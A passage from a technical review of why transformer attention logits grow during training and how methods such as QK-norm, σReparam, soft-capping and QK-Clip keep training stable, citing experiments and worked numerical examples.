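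They hypothesize that Muon's updates are more likely to line up with directions in which the matrix already stretches strongly, because both the updates and the weights Muon produces spread over many directions. An update that lines up would add to the existing stretch, and multiplying W_Q and W_K would compound the effect. As evidence, they found that the singular values of Moonlight, an earlier 16-billion-parameter model, were more evenly spread after training with Muon than with Adam. This supports the premise about the weights, but it does not show that updates line up with the strongest directions.

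Muon does not always cause very large logits, and they can also occur with other optimizers. Wang and colleagues saw stable logits in a 160-million-parameter model, far smaller than the 53-billion-parameter model whose logits passed 1,000. In Moonlight, the largest logit peaked at about 120 and then fell without intervention. 苏剑林 also found very large logits in DeepSeek-V3, a model trained with Adam.

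Anson and Aitchison tested whether the updates to W_Q and W_K cause the instability. When they trained models of about 1 billion parameters with Muon at a high learning rate, lowering the rate for these two matrices alone stabilised training. During the development of Kimi K2, 苏剑林 tried both a lower learning rate and stronger weight decay on the same matrices, and found neither effective. The results may differ because of model scale or training length. Anson and Aitchison stopped after 5,000 steps, while logits above 100 first appeared in Kimi K2 only after about 7,000.

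Growth in Kimi K2 was limited to some heads and did not last. The team used QK-Clip, which scales down a head's query and key weights when its largest logit exceeds a limit, set to 100 for this model. Only 12.7% of the heads reached the limit. After 70,000 of about 220,000 steps, the largest logit in every head had fallen below 100, so the clipping no longer had any effect. 苏剑林 attributes the decline to weight decay, which shrinks a matrix in proportion to its size and so can outweigh the optimiser's updates once the early, unstable phase is over.

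## Attention entropy collapse and unstable training

As logits grow into the hundreds, attention weights can become almost one-hot, making the entropy of a row fall to nearly zero. *Stabilizing Transformer Training by Preventing Attention Entropy Collapse*, by Zhai, Likhomanenko and colleagues at Apple, calls this entropy collapse. They tracked attention entropy during training, averaged over all positions, heads and examples. In a well-tuned vision transformer, early oscillations in the loss coincided with sharp dips in entropy. When they doubled the learning rate, the entropy fell to near zero and training diverged. Low entropy also accompanied unstable loss in machine translation and speech recognition. *TQL* (2026) reports a similar collapse, with a drop in performance, in transformers that learn to estimate the future reward of an action.

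The correlation leaves open whether sharp attention destabilises training or whether growing queries and keys cause both.

### How low the entropy can go

Zhai and colleagues proved a lower bound on the entropy that depends only on the sizes of the weights and inputs. Let X be the matrix whose rows are the token vectors, and define

σ = ||W_Qᵀ W_K||₂ ||X Xᵀ||₂

where ||·||₂ is the spectral norm. They leave out the factor 1/√d_k, which would divide σ by √d_k. For a row with n available tokens,

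H ≥ ln(1 + (n − 1)b) + σ √(n(n − 1)) b / (1 + (n − 1)b)

where b = exp(−σ √(n/(n − 1))).

The proof uses only the fact that each row of logits has a Euclidean norm of at most σ. The lowest-entropy row within this bound has one logit close to σ and n − 1 equal logits just below zero. With 1,024 tokens and σ = 10, the top logit is 9.995 and the others are about −0.01. The maximum entropy for 1,024 tokens is 6.93 nats.

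| σ | Lowest possible entropy (nats) | Largest weight in that row |
|---|---|---|
| 5 | 6.43 | 0.127 |
| 10 | 0.49 | 0.956 |
| 20 | 0.00004 | above 0.999 |

The bound drops steeply around σ = ln n, which is 6.9 here, where the exponential of the top logit matches the sum of the exponentials of all the others. For larger σ, the bound shrinks roughly as nσe^(−σ).

This is the lowest entropy possible for weights and inputs of a given size, and the actual entropy can be far higher. If all the keys are identical, every row has an entropy of 6.93 nats at any σ.

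The gap between the bound and the actual entropy is large even in an ordinary head at initialisation. Suppose 1,024 token vectors each have 768 coordinates and a norm of √768, and a head of dimension 64 maps them to queries and keys whose coordinates have unit variance. The log-normal approximation gives an entropy of about 6.4 nats. The eigenvalues of X Xᵀ sum to 1,024 × 768 and at most 768 of them are non-zero, so the largest is at least 1,024. The spectral norm of the weight product is around 1 or higher, so σ is above 100 even after division by √64. The bound is then effectively zero while the entropy is still high, which shows that large weights allow collapse but don't guarantee it.

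### Cutting the temperature during training

To test for a causal link, Zhai and colleagues changed the sharpness of attention directly. They trained a vision transformer on ImageNet for 100 epochs and divided the logits in every layer by a temperature, initially 1. At the start of a chosen epoch, they lowered the temperature to 0.1, which multiplied the logits by ten.

The cut at epoch 10 came during warm-up, while the learning rate was still rising from its low starting value. It reduced the entropy in the first layer to near zero, and training became unstable. The cut at epoch 50 reduced the entropy less, and the model recovered, although its accuracy stayed below that of an undisturbed run.

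In further tests that changed the temperature at epoch 10, values below 0.15 destabilised training, while values between 0.16 and 1 caused only a moderate drop in entropy, followed by recovery. Raising the temperature to 100 lowered accuracy but did not make training unstable, so a sudden change in temperature cannot by itself explain the instability.

Their explanation involves the curvature of the loss, or how fast the gradient changes as the weights move. They measured it as the largest eigenvalue, in magnitude, of the Hessian, the matrix of second derivatives. If the loss is a quadratic valley with curvature λ, a gradient descent step with learning rate η multiplies the distance from the bottom by 1 − ηλ. With a learning rate of 0.1 and a curvature of 25, this factor is −1.5, so every step overshoots and ends up farther away. The distance grows whenever λ exceeds 2/η. For Adam with the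 usual momentum of 0.9, the threshold is 38/η. The curvature crossed this threshold after the cut at epoch 10 but stayed below it after the cut at epoch 50.

The comparison with the threshold is only approximate. Wortsman and colleagues describe the limit of 38/η as applying to the curvature after Adam has rescaled each weight's step, but Zhai and colleagues measured the curvature without this rescaling.

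Besides lowering the entropy, a tenfold cut in temperature makes the logits ten times as sensitive to changes in the queries and keys, so the same weight update moves them ten times as far. The experiment shows that suddenly sharper attention can destabilise training, but it doesn't separate the effect of low entropy from that of the greater sensitivity.

### Low entropy without a crash

Low attention entropy does not always accompany failed training. Attention sinks lower the entropy of many language models that trained successfully. *On the Role of Hidden States of Modern Hopfield Network in Transformer* (2025) found low entropy in some layers of both a standard transformer and an improved version, so the improvement did not come from raising entropy.

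Qi, He and colleagues (2025), in *Taming Transformer Without Using Learning Rate Warmup*, distinguish a benign from a malignant collapse. In the benign form, each token attends almost only to itself. The attention layer then does little more than apply a linear map to each token separately, which wastes its capacity but does not crash training. In the malignant form, the attention matrix has low rank, so its rows span only a few independent directions. In the extreme case, all tokens attend to the same one.

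Entropy cannot tell these two patterns apart, but other properties of the attention matrix can.

| Attention among n tokens | Entropy | Rank | Frobenius norm | Spectral norm |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Each token attends equally to all | ln n | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Each token attends only to itself | 0 | n | √n | 1 |
| All tokens attend to the same one | 0 | 1 | √n | √n |

Qi and colleagues trained a vision transformer without warm-up until it crashed. The largest singular value of W_Qᵀ W_K rose gradually, then jumped to around 200,000 as the loss diverged. They also measured how much of the sum of squared singular values came from the largest few. In a head of dimension 64, the top four would account for 6.25% if all 64 were equal. In the crashed model, fewer than ten singular values made up nearly the whole sum. The sum was spread over many directions in a successful run, and was also fairly evenly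 spread in benign collapse.

They call this spectral energy concentration and offer a theorem that it causes malignant collapse when the token vectors also have low rank. The proof assumes that the softmax does not raise the rank much, but this assumption can fail. For example, eight token vectors could be equally spaced on a circle in two dimensions, with each logit equal to 100 times the cosine of the angle between two of them. The logit matrix then has rank 2 and two large singular values. Each token's logit with itself is 100 and its next highest is 71, so every token attends almost entirely to itself and the attention matrix has rank 8. Concentration is well documented in the crashed runs, but it does not guarantee malignant collapse.

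Limiting the relative size of each update let the same kinds of model train without warm-up. This supports the view that rapid weight growth causes the crash, but the limit applied to all weight matrices, so the result does not isolate the effect of the query and key weights.

### Is the softmax to blame?

Hong and Lee (2025), in *Variance Sensitivity Induces Attention Entropy Collapse in Transformers*, attribute entropy collapse to softmax's sensitivity to the variance of the logits. When they drew 200 random logits with standard deviations of 1, 2, 4 and 8, the softmax entropy was 4.9, 3.7, 2.3 and 0.012 nats, respectively. With linear attention based on ReLU features, the entropy stayed near 5.0 nats at all four settings.

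They then trained a LLaMA model with about 1 billion parameters and a small transformer with only attention layers. With softmax, entropy fell and the loss became unstable in both. With ReLU features, both models kept higher entropy and trained stably. The collapse in the small model shows that feed-forward layers are not required for it to occur.

They also measured how far the small model's final loss rose above its best value, averaged over a wide range of learning rates. The average was 2.30 for softmax, 1.03 for ReLU features, and 1.14 for softmax with QK-layernorm, which limits the variance of the logits. Softmax can therefore train stably if its logits stay moderate, so the collapse depends on softmax's sensitivity but is triggered by logit growth.

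Wortsman and colleagues replaced the softmax with a squared ReLU and still saw logit growth destabilise training. This seems to conflict with the results above, but the two methods respond very differently to vector length. The squared ReLU acts on each logit separately and the weights need not sum to one, so doubling all the queries and keys multiplies every positive logit by 4 and its weight by 16. In Hong and Lee's linear attention, a common factor in the ReLU features cancels, so the same doubling leaves the weights unchanged.

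Both results fit the idea that training becomes unstable when the output of attention is highly sensitive to the norms of the queries and keys. With softmax, this sensitivity also lowers the entropy. With the squared ReLU, the weights do not form a probability distribution, so low entropy cannot be the cause.

Wortsman and colleagues imposed large logits on a small model with every query and key fixed at the same norm, so the logits could not grow uncontrollably during training. The loss still worsened at logits of about 1,000, so large logits can hurt training even without feedback between queries and keys.

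One likely reason is that such a model can hardly average over several tokens. To produce typical logits of 1,000 in a head of dimension 64, the method gives each query and key vector a norm of about 253, so a logit is 8,000 times the cosine. Two tokens then get similar weights only if their cosines with the query differ by less than about 1/8,000. The test measured a worse loss, but it did not show that large fixed logits make training oscillate or diverge.

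### Do gradients vanish or explode?

Researchers disagree about what entropy collapse does to gradients. Hoffmann, Schrodi and colleagues (2024), in *Eureka-Moments in Transformers*, write that overly concentrated attention makes gradients vanish because all the derivatives of a saturated softmax are near zero. They cite Zhai and colleagues for this, but Zhai and colleagues associate entropy collapse with high gradient norms. Hong and Lee also saw the gradient norm spike as the entropy fell.

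Most of the conflict disappears when one separates the two routes by which gradients pass back through attention. The first goes through the attention weights to the queries and keys. It contains the softmax derivatives, so it closes for a row that is almost one-hot. The second goes to the values. If G_i is the gradient on the output for token i, the gradient on the value of token j is

∂L/∂v_j = Σ_i a_ij G_i

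This sum contains no softmax derivative. If 1,024 tokens all attend to one token, that token's value gets the sum of 1,024 gradients, and the other values get none. Qi and colleagues also conclude that in malignant collapse, most positions get no gradient, while a few get large, noisy ones.

Hong and Lee explain the explosion with an upper bound on the derivative of the attention output with respect to its input. The bound contains the Frobenius norm of the attention matrix, which rises from 1 for uniform rows to √n for one-hot rows. However, a large upper bound does not imply a large gradient. The Frobenius norm is √n whether all tokens attend to the same token or each attends only to itself, and the second case is benign because each value receives the gradient of just one output. The spectral norm distinguishes the two cases, since it is √n in the first and 1 in the second.

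Even the route to the queries and keys need not close completely. Suppose that two keys compete in a row and that their scores differ by δ before the inverse temperature β multiplies them. The derivative of the first key's weight a with respect to δ is

da/dδ = β a(1 − a)

As attention sharpens, this derivative grows without limit at a tie, where it equals β/4, and shrinks towards zero away from a tie. If δ varies from text to text with probability density p near δ = 0, the average derivative approaches p for large β, but the average of its square grows as βp/6. Raising β from 10 to 1,000 makes the root mean square about ten times as large, although far fewer rows contribute to it. A typical row then has almost no gradient on its query, and most of the total gradient comes from rare, large contributions.

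The experiment by Hoffmann and colleagues is weak evidence about collapse itself. Their models had to compare two digits to find out which of two clothing images to classify, and many stayed stuck for hundreds of epochs. Small softmax gradients contributed to this, and normalising the logits helped. But the stuck models were attending to the wrong tokens, with weights that were neither uniform nor one-hot.

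### Rank collapse

In rank collapse, the token vectors become nearly identical, so the matrix X approaches rank one. A single layer of uniform attention has this effect on its output, because every token receives the same average of the values. *Transformers Get Stable* (2024) describes an earlier finding that the token vectors of a transformer at initialisation became almost identical after only 12 layers. Either dropout, which randomly sets some activations to zero, or smaller layer outputs can prevent this.

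Rank collapse also stops the queries and keys from learning. If all the values are the same, moving attention from one token to another does not change the output. The loss then has the same derivative with respect to every attention weight in a row, so its derivative with respect to every logit is zero. Gradients can therefore vanish at maximum entropy as well as near zero entropy.

*Two failure modes of deep transformers and how to avoid them* (2025) studies both kinds of collapse at initialisation. Its theory predicts which starting conditions cause each kind in a 60-layer BERT, and models that started in either state failed to train. Here entropy collapse is present before the first update, whereas Zhai and colleagues observed it developing during training.

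The obvious remedies pull in opposite directions. An earlier theorem shows that larger query and key weights slow rank collapse, while the entropy bound favours smaller ones. Bao, Hataya and Karakida (2024), in *Self-attention Networks Localize When QK-eigenspectrum Concentrates*, argue that a suitable set of eigenvalues can avoid both. Let W be W_Qᵀ W_K multiplied by a covariance matrix of the inputs, with d eigenvalues. Their variance is

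tr(W²)/d − (tr(W)/d)²

where tr is the trace, the sum of the eigenvalues. They recommend keeping the mean eigenvalue away from zero, which slows rank collapse, and making the variance small, which keeps the entropy high.

If W has 128 eigenvalues of 0.1 each, for example, its trace is 12.8 and its largest eigenvalue is 0.1. With one eigenvalue of 12.8 and 127 of 0, the trace is the same, but the largest eigenvalue is 128 times as big. When W is symmetric, its spectral norm is also 128 times as big, which permits a much lower entropy.

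Bao and colleagues say that the eigenspectrum concentrates when the eigenvalues lie close together, so that W stretches all directions about equally. Qi and colleagues use "spectral energy concentration" for the opposite case, in which a few directions dominate. The terms conflict, but the two papers agree that weights dominated by a few directions are a danger.

Bao and colleagues tested the idea in a one-layer language model with a single head, using a penalty that controls the trace and the size of W_Qᵀ W_K. Entropy was higher and predictions were better when the penalty was stronger. Their theory assumes that the token vectors follow a Gaussian random walk, and they could not fully explain why the predictions improved.

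Most transformers also cannot have nearly equal, non-zero eigenvalues, because their head dimension is smaller than the dimension of their token vectors. If a head has dimension 64 and the token vectors have dimension 768, at least 704 of the 768 eigenvalues are zero. In the test, both dimensions were 128.

Rank collapse and entropy collapse can also occur together. When all tokens attend only to the same token, the entropy is zero and every token receives the same value. Qi and colleagues suggest that the two reinforce each other across layers. Similar token vectors produce weight updates in only a few directions, which concentrate W_Qᵀ W_K. Attention then falls on a few tokens, and the vectors in the next layer become even more similar.

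### Collapse from rounding errors

Training usually runs at low numerical precision to save time and memory. A common format is bfloat16, in which neighbouring numbers between 1 and 2 are 1/128 apart. *Mechanism-Aligned Observability for Training Instability of Large Language Models* (2026) summarises work by Qiu and Yao, who traced a training failure to biased rounding errors in FlashAttention. FlashAttention computes attention in small blocks and keeps running totals instead of storing the whole attention matrix.

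*One QK Channel, Many Sources* (Xie, Xie et al., 2026) reproduced this failure in a small GPT-2 by storing the running totals in bfloat16 instead of the standard 32-bit precision. All six bfloat16 runs collapsed after 700 to 1,400 steps. With 32-bit totals, neither of two runs had collapsed after 4,900 steps, and a separate long run was still healthy after 103,400.

To find which part of the model the errors had to reach, they then computed both faulty and accurate gradients at each step and used the accurate ones for only one part of the network. The table combines results from four kinds of model, the largest with 350 million parameters.

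| Part with accurate gradients | Runs that collapsed |
|---|---|
| None | 6 of 6 |
| Queries and keys | 0 of 8 |
| Feed-forward layers | 7 of 8 |

The eighth run with accurate feed-forward gradients did not collapse, but its loss stalled at 4.50. The runs with accurate gradients for queries and keys ended with losses between 3.23 and 3.88.

The errors could arise outside attention. Xie and colleagues also rounded weight gradients to four bits in four runs, in some only those of the feed-forward layers and in others only those of the value matrices. All four runs collapsed after the largest singular value of W_Q grew out of control.

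Whether an error kept the same sign mattered more than its size. All five runs collapsed when the sign of the error in each head tended to persist from step to step. None of four runs collapsed when the signs were scrambled but the magnitudes kept. This is probably because errors of the same sign add up, while errors of random sign largely cancel. After 1,000 steps, unit errors of constant sign total 1,000 in magnitude, but those of random sign typically total about 32.

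A further experiment tested whether the growth of the query and key weights causes the collapse. At each step, the researchers removed the part of the update along the three strongest directions of W_Q and W_K, then rescaled the rest to the update's original size. The largest singular value of W_Q stayed between 11.1 and 15.4, and none of four runs had collapsed after 15,900 steps. When they instead removed an equally large part of the update from other directions, the largest singular value rose to between 237 and 491.

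Two of these four control runs collapsed. The weights in the other two also grew out of control, but those runs did not collapse within the same number of steps, so a very large spectral norm does not immediately cause collapse. Four new runs of this second kind all collapsed on a longer schedule. None of the main experiments used weight decay, which would have counteracted the growth, so they may overstate how easily such errors cause collapse in ordinary training.

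The study also offers evidence on whether sharp attention itself causes the collapse. In a run already heading for collapse, Xie and colleagues capped the logits inside the softmax, which limits how sharp attention can become. The cap prevented the failure only when its derivative also applied in the backward pass, where it reduces the gradient that flows from saturated logits to the queries and keys. Without the derivative, the cap still limited sharpness, but the gradients could still enlarge the query and key vectors, and the run failed.

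## Normalising queries and keys, and other limits on the logits

QK-norm gives every query and key a standard length just before the dot product, so larger query and key weights no longer produce larger logits. With RMSNorm, the usual choice in language models, an attention head works in five steps:

1. Multiply each token vector by W_Q and W_K to get a query q and a key k.
2. Divide each query and key by its root mean square, which is ||q||/√d_k for a query. Every vector then has a norm of √d_k.
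3. Multiply each coordinate by a learned gain. All tokens share the same gains, but queries and keys have separate ones, g_q and g_k.
4. Rotate the results with RoPE.
5. Take the dot products, divide them by √d_k and apply the softmax.

In a head of dimension 2, the query (3, 4) has a root mean square of 3.54. Dividing by this gives (0.85, 1.13), whose norm is √2. The query (30, 40) normalises to the same vector. Gains of 2 and 0.5 on the two components then turn both queries into (1.70, 0.57).

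Because a rotation does not change a vector's length, steps 2 and 4 could swap places if all the gains were equal. Unequal gains stretch some coordinates more than others, so applying them after the rotation would give different logits.

### How QK-norm spread, and its variants

Henry and colleagues introduced the method in *Query-Key Normalization for Transformers* (2020). Han, Zhao and colleagues write in *QK-Normed MLA* (2026) that it was meant to reduce softmax saturation. It became a remedy for unstable training in 2023, when Dehghani and colleagues trained a vision transformer with 22 billion parameters. Wortsman and colleagues recount that the model's attention logits grew until its attention weights were nearly one-hot. Dehghani and colleagues solved this by applying LayerNorm to the queries and keys, which is called QK-layernorm.

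Language models have mostly adopted the RMSNorm version, which Qwen 3, OLMo 2, OLMo 3 and Google's Gemma 3 all use. Some models normalise each head's query separately, while others join the queries of all heads in a layer into one long vector and normalise that. The gains vary too. Govindarajan and colleagues describe one version with a gain for each coordinate, shared across heads, and another with a single number per head. *IMU-1* (2026), a recipe for training small language models, uses one learned scalar.

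The table compares the versions for a layer with 12 heads of dimension 64.

| Version | Vector with a fixed length before gains | Learned gains |
|---|---|---|
| Per head, gains shared across heads | Each head's query or key | 128 |
| Whole layer | The joined queries or keys of all heads | 1,536 |
| Per head, one scalar for each head | Each head's query or key | 12 |
| Per head, one scalar | Each head's query or key | 1 |

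Wortsman and colleagues found that per-head normalisation with shared gains worked slightly better than whole-layer normalisation, despite having fewer learned parameters. Kim, Han and Kim (2026) point out in *SwiftQK* that OLMoE, OLMo 2 and OLMo 3 nevertheless normalise the whole layer.

Whole-layer normalisation also slows models that run on several GPUs. Tensor parallelism splits each layer across GPUs, so no GPU holds the full query or key. Kim and colleagues compared tensor parallelism with pipeline parallelism, which gives each GPU a different set of layers. On four GPUs, tensor parallelism cut prompt-processing time by 36.2% for the original OLMo, which has no QK-norm, but by only 7.5% for OLMo 2 and 12.0% for OLMo 3. In the two newer models, QK-norm took about 30% of the time under tensor parallelism, mostly to exchange query and key vectors between GPUs.

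To find the root mean square, each GPU only has to send the sum of its squared coordinates, not the coordinates themselves. Kim and colleagues used this to cut the time spent on QK-norm by 81–94%. Per-head normalisation needs no exchange if each GPU holds complete heads.

### How large the logits can become

With all gains equal to 1 and per-head normalisation, every query and key has norm √d_k. The logit is therefore

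s_ij = √d_k × √d_k × cos θ_ij / √d_k = √d_k cos θ_ij

The logit of a normalised query and key always lies between −√d_k and √d_k, which is ±8 for a head of dimension 64 and ±11.3 for dimension 128. This bound rules out the logits in the thousands that accompany failed training runs.

Sharp attention is still possible. If one of 1,024 keys has the same direction as the query and all the others have the opposite direction, the logits are 8 and −8 and the entropy is only 0.002 nats. If the other keys are perpendicular to the query, the aligned key gets 74% of the attention, and this share shrinks as the text gets longer.

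The gains can raise the bound. Let u and v be the normalised query and key before the gains. Without RoPE, the logit is

s = Σ_c g_q,c g_k,c u_c v_c / √d_k

and the Cauchy–Schwarz inequality gives

|s| ≤ √d_k × max_c |g_q,c g_k,c|

With RoPE, the bound uses the largest query gain times the largest key gain within the same coordinate pair. For random directions, the typical size of a logit is the root mean square of the gain products over all coordinates.

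The maximum logit can therefore grow much more than the typical logit. Suppose all 64 gain products start at 1, so the typical logit is 1 and the bound is 8. If one product rises to 16 and the other 63 fall to 0.5, the typical logit only doubles, but the bound rises to 128. *Shortcut Before Circuit* (2026), which studies how small transformers handle conflicting information, reports gains spreading out in this way. They all started at 2, and during training their mean fell while the largest roughly doubled.

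Normalising queries and keys across the whole layer bounds the logits less tightly than normalising them per head. With 12 heads of dimension 64, the joined vector has a norm of √768, and in principle all of that norm could be concentrated in one head. If this happened in the same head for both a query and a key, their logit could reach 768/8 = 96, twelve times the per-head limit of 8.

### What happens to a token's own length

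If queries and keys each have a single scalar gain, the inverse temperature of a head that multiplies the alignments is

β = g_q g_k √d_k

and it is the same for every token. One token can still attend more sharply than another, but only because its query has a different pattern of cosines with the keys. A standard head could also achieve this by lengthening the query.

A separate gain for each coordinate lets the lengths of queries and keys vary a little more. With gains of 2 and 0.5, a normalised query along the first axis of a two-dimensional head is four times as long as one along the second. A model can therefore make attention sharper for queries in some directions than in others. Normalisation still removes the difference between a long query and a short one in the same direction, and Tao and colleagues conclude that gains shared across tokens cannot restore it.

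A trace of the input's length survives because of a small constant ε, which practical versions of RMSNorm include to avoid division by zero:

N(z) = z / √(||z||²/d_k + ε)

For an input z = r u with a fixed direction u, Tao and colleagues show that the output changes with r at the rate

||∂N/∂r|| = ε ||u|| / (r² c + ε)^(3/2), where c = ||u||²/d_k

For long inputs, this rate falls as 1/r³. The next table shows the resulting norms in a head of dimension 64 with ε = 10⁻⁶ and unit gains.

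| Norm before normalisation | Norm after normalisation |
|---|---|
| 800 | 8.00 |
| 8 | 8.00 |
| 0.08 | 7.96 |
| 0.008 | 5.66 |
| 0.0008 | 0.80 |

Normalisation preserves much of a vector's relative length only if the vector is about a thousand times shorter than usual. For ordinary queries and keys, the output is practically independent of the input's length, which may reduce accuracy somewhat.

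Normalisation also breaks the feedback that makes queries and keys grow together. Wortsman and colleagues derive the gradient that passes back through LayerNorm. For RMSNorm with unit gains and a negligible ε, the corresponding formula is

∂L/∂q = (1/ρ) (G − (G · q̂/d_k) q̂)

where ρ is the root mean square of q, q̂ is the normalised query and G is the gradient on q̂. The bracket removes the part of G that points along the query, so the gradient only turns the query and does not lengthen it. G is a weighted sum of normalised keys, so long raw keys no longer enlarge it. The factor 1/ρ also makes the gradient smaller for a longer raw query.

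W_Q and W_K can still grow, because steps at right angles to a matrix increase its norm. With normalisation, this growth leaves the logits unchanged but acts like a lower learning rate for the matrix. If W_Q becomes ten times as large, a weight update of a given size turns the queries only about a tenth as far.

### Training at high learning rates

Wortsman and colleagues tested QK-layernorm by training language models of several sizes at seven peak learning rates from 0.0003 to 0.3. Models without QK-layernorm diverged at the higher rates, but a 1.2-billion-parameter model with it still reached a low loss at 0.3.

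They summarise each sweep with a measure called learning rate sensitivity:

average over learning rates η of min(ℓ(η), ℓ₀) − ℓ*

where ℓ(η) is the final loss at rate η, ℓ₀ is the loss at initialisation and ℓ* is the lowest loss in the sweep. A run that diverges counts as no worse than an untrained model. QK-layernorm reduced this sensitivity considerably, although it still rose with model size. Below the rate at which the standard models became unstable, the loss curves with and without QK-layernorm were indistinguishable.

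High learning rates caused other problems that QK-layernorm did not solve. The larger models remained unstable at a learning rate of 0.3 unless the warm-up was long. At this rate, the gradients of a model with 4.8 billion parameters were so small that epsilon, a normally negligible constant in the AdamW optimiser, shrank the updates. Reducing epsilon from 10⁻⁸ to 10⁻¹⁵ improved the loss, while raising it to 10⁻⁶ made training diverge.

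### Gains that keep growing

Two papers from 2026 report that logits can keep rising under QK-norm because the gains grow. In a 400-million-parameter language model, Han and colleagues saw the largest logit rise more and more slowly, then level off. They attribute the rise to the gains, the only learned factors that can still enlarge the logits.

In *NVIDIA Kumo Tabular*, Qu, Hudovernik and colleagues (2026) had more trouble with this growth when they trained transformers to predict missing labels in tables. Without QK-norm, growth in the attention scale made the gradient norm and the loss jump suddenly. Adding QK-norm helped, but its gains and a separate learned scale for the queries kept growing in one layer. The loss stayed almost constant during this growth, and the gradient norm rose only later, so neither gave early warning.

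Qu and colleagues removed the gains and the extra query scale. They kept one learned coefficient per head, which multiplies a factor that depends on the size of the table, and applied weight decay to the coefficient. This version trained stably. However, in the first stage of training their regression models, the coefficient's average in one layer became about 30 times as large in bfloat16 as in a more precise 16-bit format, and predictions got worse.

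They suspect a feedback loop between the sharpness of attention and the size of its output. If a head averages 100 value vectors of norm 1 that point in unrelated directions, the output has a norm of about 0.1, compared with 1 if it attends to only one of them. When a larger output reduces the loss, training favours sharper attention, which enlarges the output further. Normalising the attention output stabilised their test runs, as this explanation predicts, but it also lowered accuracy. Their models were not language models and had more learned scales than usual, so ordinary QK-norm may be less prone to this problem.

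### Limiting the weights or the logits directly

Zhai and colleagues proposed a different method, σReparam, in *Stabilizing Transformer Training by Preventing Attention Entropy Collapse*. It replaces each weight matrix W with

Ŵ = γ W / ||W||₂

where ||W||₂ is the spectral norm and γ is a learned number that starts at 1. The largest factor by which Ŵ can stretch a vector is then |γ|. In an attention head, this gives

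|s_ij| ≤ |γ_Q γ_K| ||x_i|| ||x_j|| / √d_k

Unlike QK-norm, σReparam lets queries differ in length, because the matrix still stretches some token vectors more than others. It also adds no computation at inference, since Ŵ can be computed once and stored. The bound can still rise if γ grows, but γ is one number per matrix, so its updates are no larger in wider models.

Zhai and colleagues trained a vision transformer with eight combinations of learning rate, batch size and warm-up. Seven baseline runs diverged. With σReparam on every linear layer, all eight runs converged, with an average accuracy of 81.4%. The σReparam runs also omitted the normalisation layers before the attention and feed-forward blocks, so the comparison does not isolate the effect of σReparam, although removing those layers would normally make training less stable.

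The learned γ seems essential. A version that fixed every spectral norm at 1 reached 69.8% accuracy, compared with 82.2% for σReparam. This restriction applied to all linear layers, so the loss may not have come from attention.

Soft-capping leaves the queries, keys and weights alone and limits each logit:

s′ = c tanh(s/c)

where c is the cap. Google's Gemma 2 used this method before Gemma 3 switched to QK-norm. With a cap of 50, small logits hardly change, while large ones approach 50.

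| Logit before the cap | Logit after the cap | Slope |
|---|---|---|
| 5 | 5.0 | 0.99 |
| 20 | 19.0 | 0.86 |
| 50 | 38.1 | 0.42 |
| 100 | 48.2 | 0.07 |
| 500 | 50.0 | below 0.001 |

The cap preserves the order of the logits but compresses the gaps between large ones. A logit of 500 would normally take almost all the weight from a logit of 100, but after the cap it gets only six times as much. The cap's slope multiplies the gradient and is close to zero for very large logits, so almost no gradient flows back through them to the queries and keys. Xie and colleagues showed in experiments that this reduction in gradient can matter more than the limit on sharpness.

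Rybakov, Chrzanowski and colleagues (2024), in *Methods of Improving LLM Training Stability*, compared these methods in a language model with 830 million parameters. They raised the learning rate in steps until training diverged. They then trained some versions on 200 billion tokens at an ordinary learning rate of 0.0003 and measured perplexity, with an uncertainty of ±0.1.

| Method | Highest rate that converged | Next rate, which diverged | Perplexity at 0.0003 |
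|---|---|---|---|
| Baseline | 0.006 | 0.008 | 11.19 |
| All logits halved | 0.008 | 0.02 | Not measured |
| σReparam | 0.02 | 0.04 | Not measured |
| Soft-capping at 50 | 0.04 | 0.06 | 11.24 |
| QK-norm | 0.04 | 0.06 | 10.84 |
| QK-norm and soft-capping | 0.06 | 0.08 | 11.00 |

Halving the logits helped least, probably because the query and key norms can grow to offset a constant factor. Soft-capping matched the stability of QK-norm but, unlike QK-norm, did not improve perplexity at the ordinary learning rate. Wortsman and colleagues, however, saw no difference with QK-norm at low learning rates.

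The extra stability from combining QK-norm with soft-capping also suggests that the gains grew. The heads in this model have dimension 64, so with unit gains no logit could exceed 8, and a cap of 50 would lower a logit of 8 only to 7.9. The cap could make much difference only if the gains had raised the logits well above this initial limit. But the sweep used only one random seed, so a difference of one step between methods could be chance.

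Rybakov and colleagues also tried normalising the outputs of the attention and feed-forward blocks in addition to the queries and keys. This did not raise the highest stable learning rate, which suggests that divergence came mainly from the queries and keys.

### Why latent attention led to other methods

Multi-head latent attention, which the Chinese company DeepSeek introduced, saves memory in a way that seemed incompatible with QK-norm. Instead of caching every token's keys and values, the model caches one shorter vector z_j, from which it can reconstruct them. If the matrix W_U turns z_j into a head's key, then

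q_i · k_j = q_i · (W_U z_j) = (W_Uᵀ q_i) · z_j

The model can therefore multiply the query by W_Uᵀ once and compare the result with the cached vectors, without reconstructing the keys. But QK-norm divides each key by its root mean square, which seems to require the full key. Recomputing or storing all the keys would lose much of the benefit of latent attention.

QK-Clip, which Kimi K2's developers used in their latent-attention model, avoids this problem because it changes only the weights during training. After each optimiser step, it looks up the largest logit S_max that each head has produced and computes

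γ = min(1, τ/S_max)

where τ is the limit. With ordinary attention, it then multiplies the head's W_Q and W_K by √γ each. If the largest logit is 400 and the limit is 100, γ is 0.25, both matrices shrink by half and all the head's logits shrink to a quarter. Tokens keep their relative differences in query and key length, and the finished model needs no extra operation. But the method responds only after a logit has become too large, and it makes moderate logits in the same head smaller as well.

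In latent attention, all heads share the part of the key that encodes position with RoPE. Shrinking it for one head would affect the others, so QK-Clip leaves it unchanged and multiplies the corresponding part of that head's query by γ instead of √γ.

Motif Technologies' *Motif 3* (2026) describes a further problem that arises when several query heads also share the rest of the key. Motif 3 is a language model with 314 billion parameters, 80 query heads and 16 key heads, so five query heads share each key. In preliminary experiments, an equal split between queries and keys repeatedly shrank the shared key weights, faster than training could restore them, until they approached zero.

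The developers suggest that the gradients from the different query heads partly cancel in the shared key. If G query heads share a key, they estimate that its ability to recover is about 1/√G of a query's. They therefore shrink the key less:

key factor = γ^r, query factor = γ^(1−r), where r = 1/(1 + √G)

For G = 5, r is about 0.31. With γ = 0.25, the key weights shrink to 65% of their size and the query weights to 38%, and the product of the two factors is still 0.25. If several heads in a group exceed the limit, the shared key uses the smallest γ among them.

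QK-Clip also needs the largest logit of each head, which fast attention code does not normally store. Motif Technologies modified that code to output this maximum and applied QK-Clip every ten steps. The limit was 100 for most of training and 200 in the final stage with texts of up to 256,000 tokens.

### Limiting how fast the logits change

Anson and Aitchison argue that the change in the logits at each step matters for stability, and not just their size. Because long queries and keys amplify each update, their method, QuacK, adjusts the learning rates:

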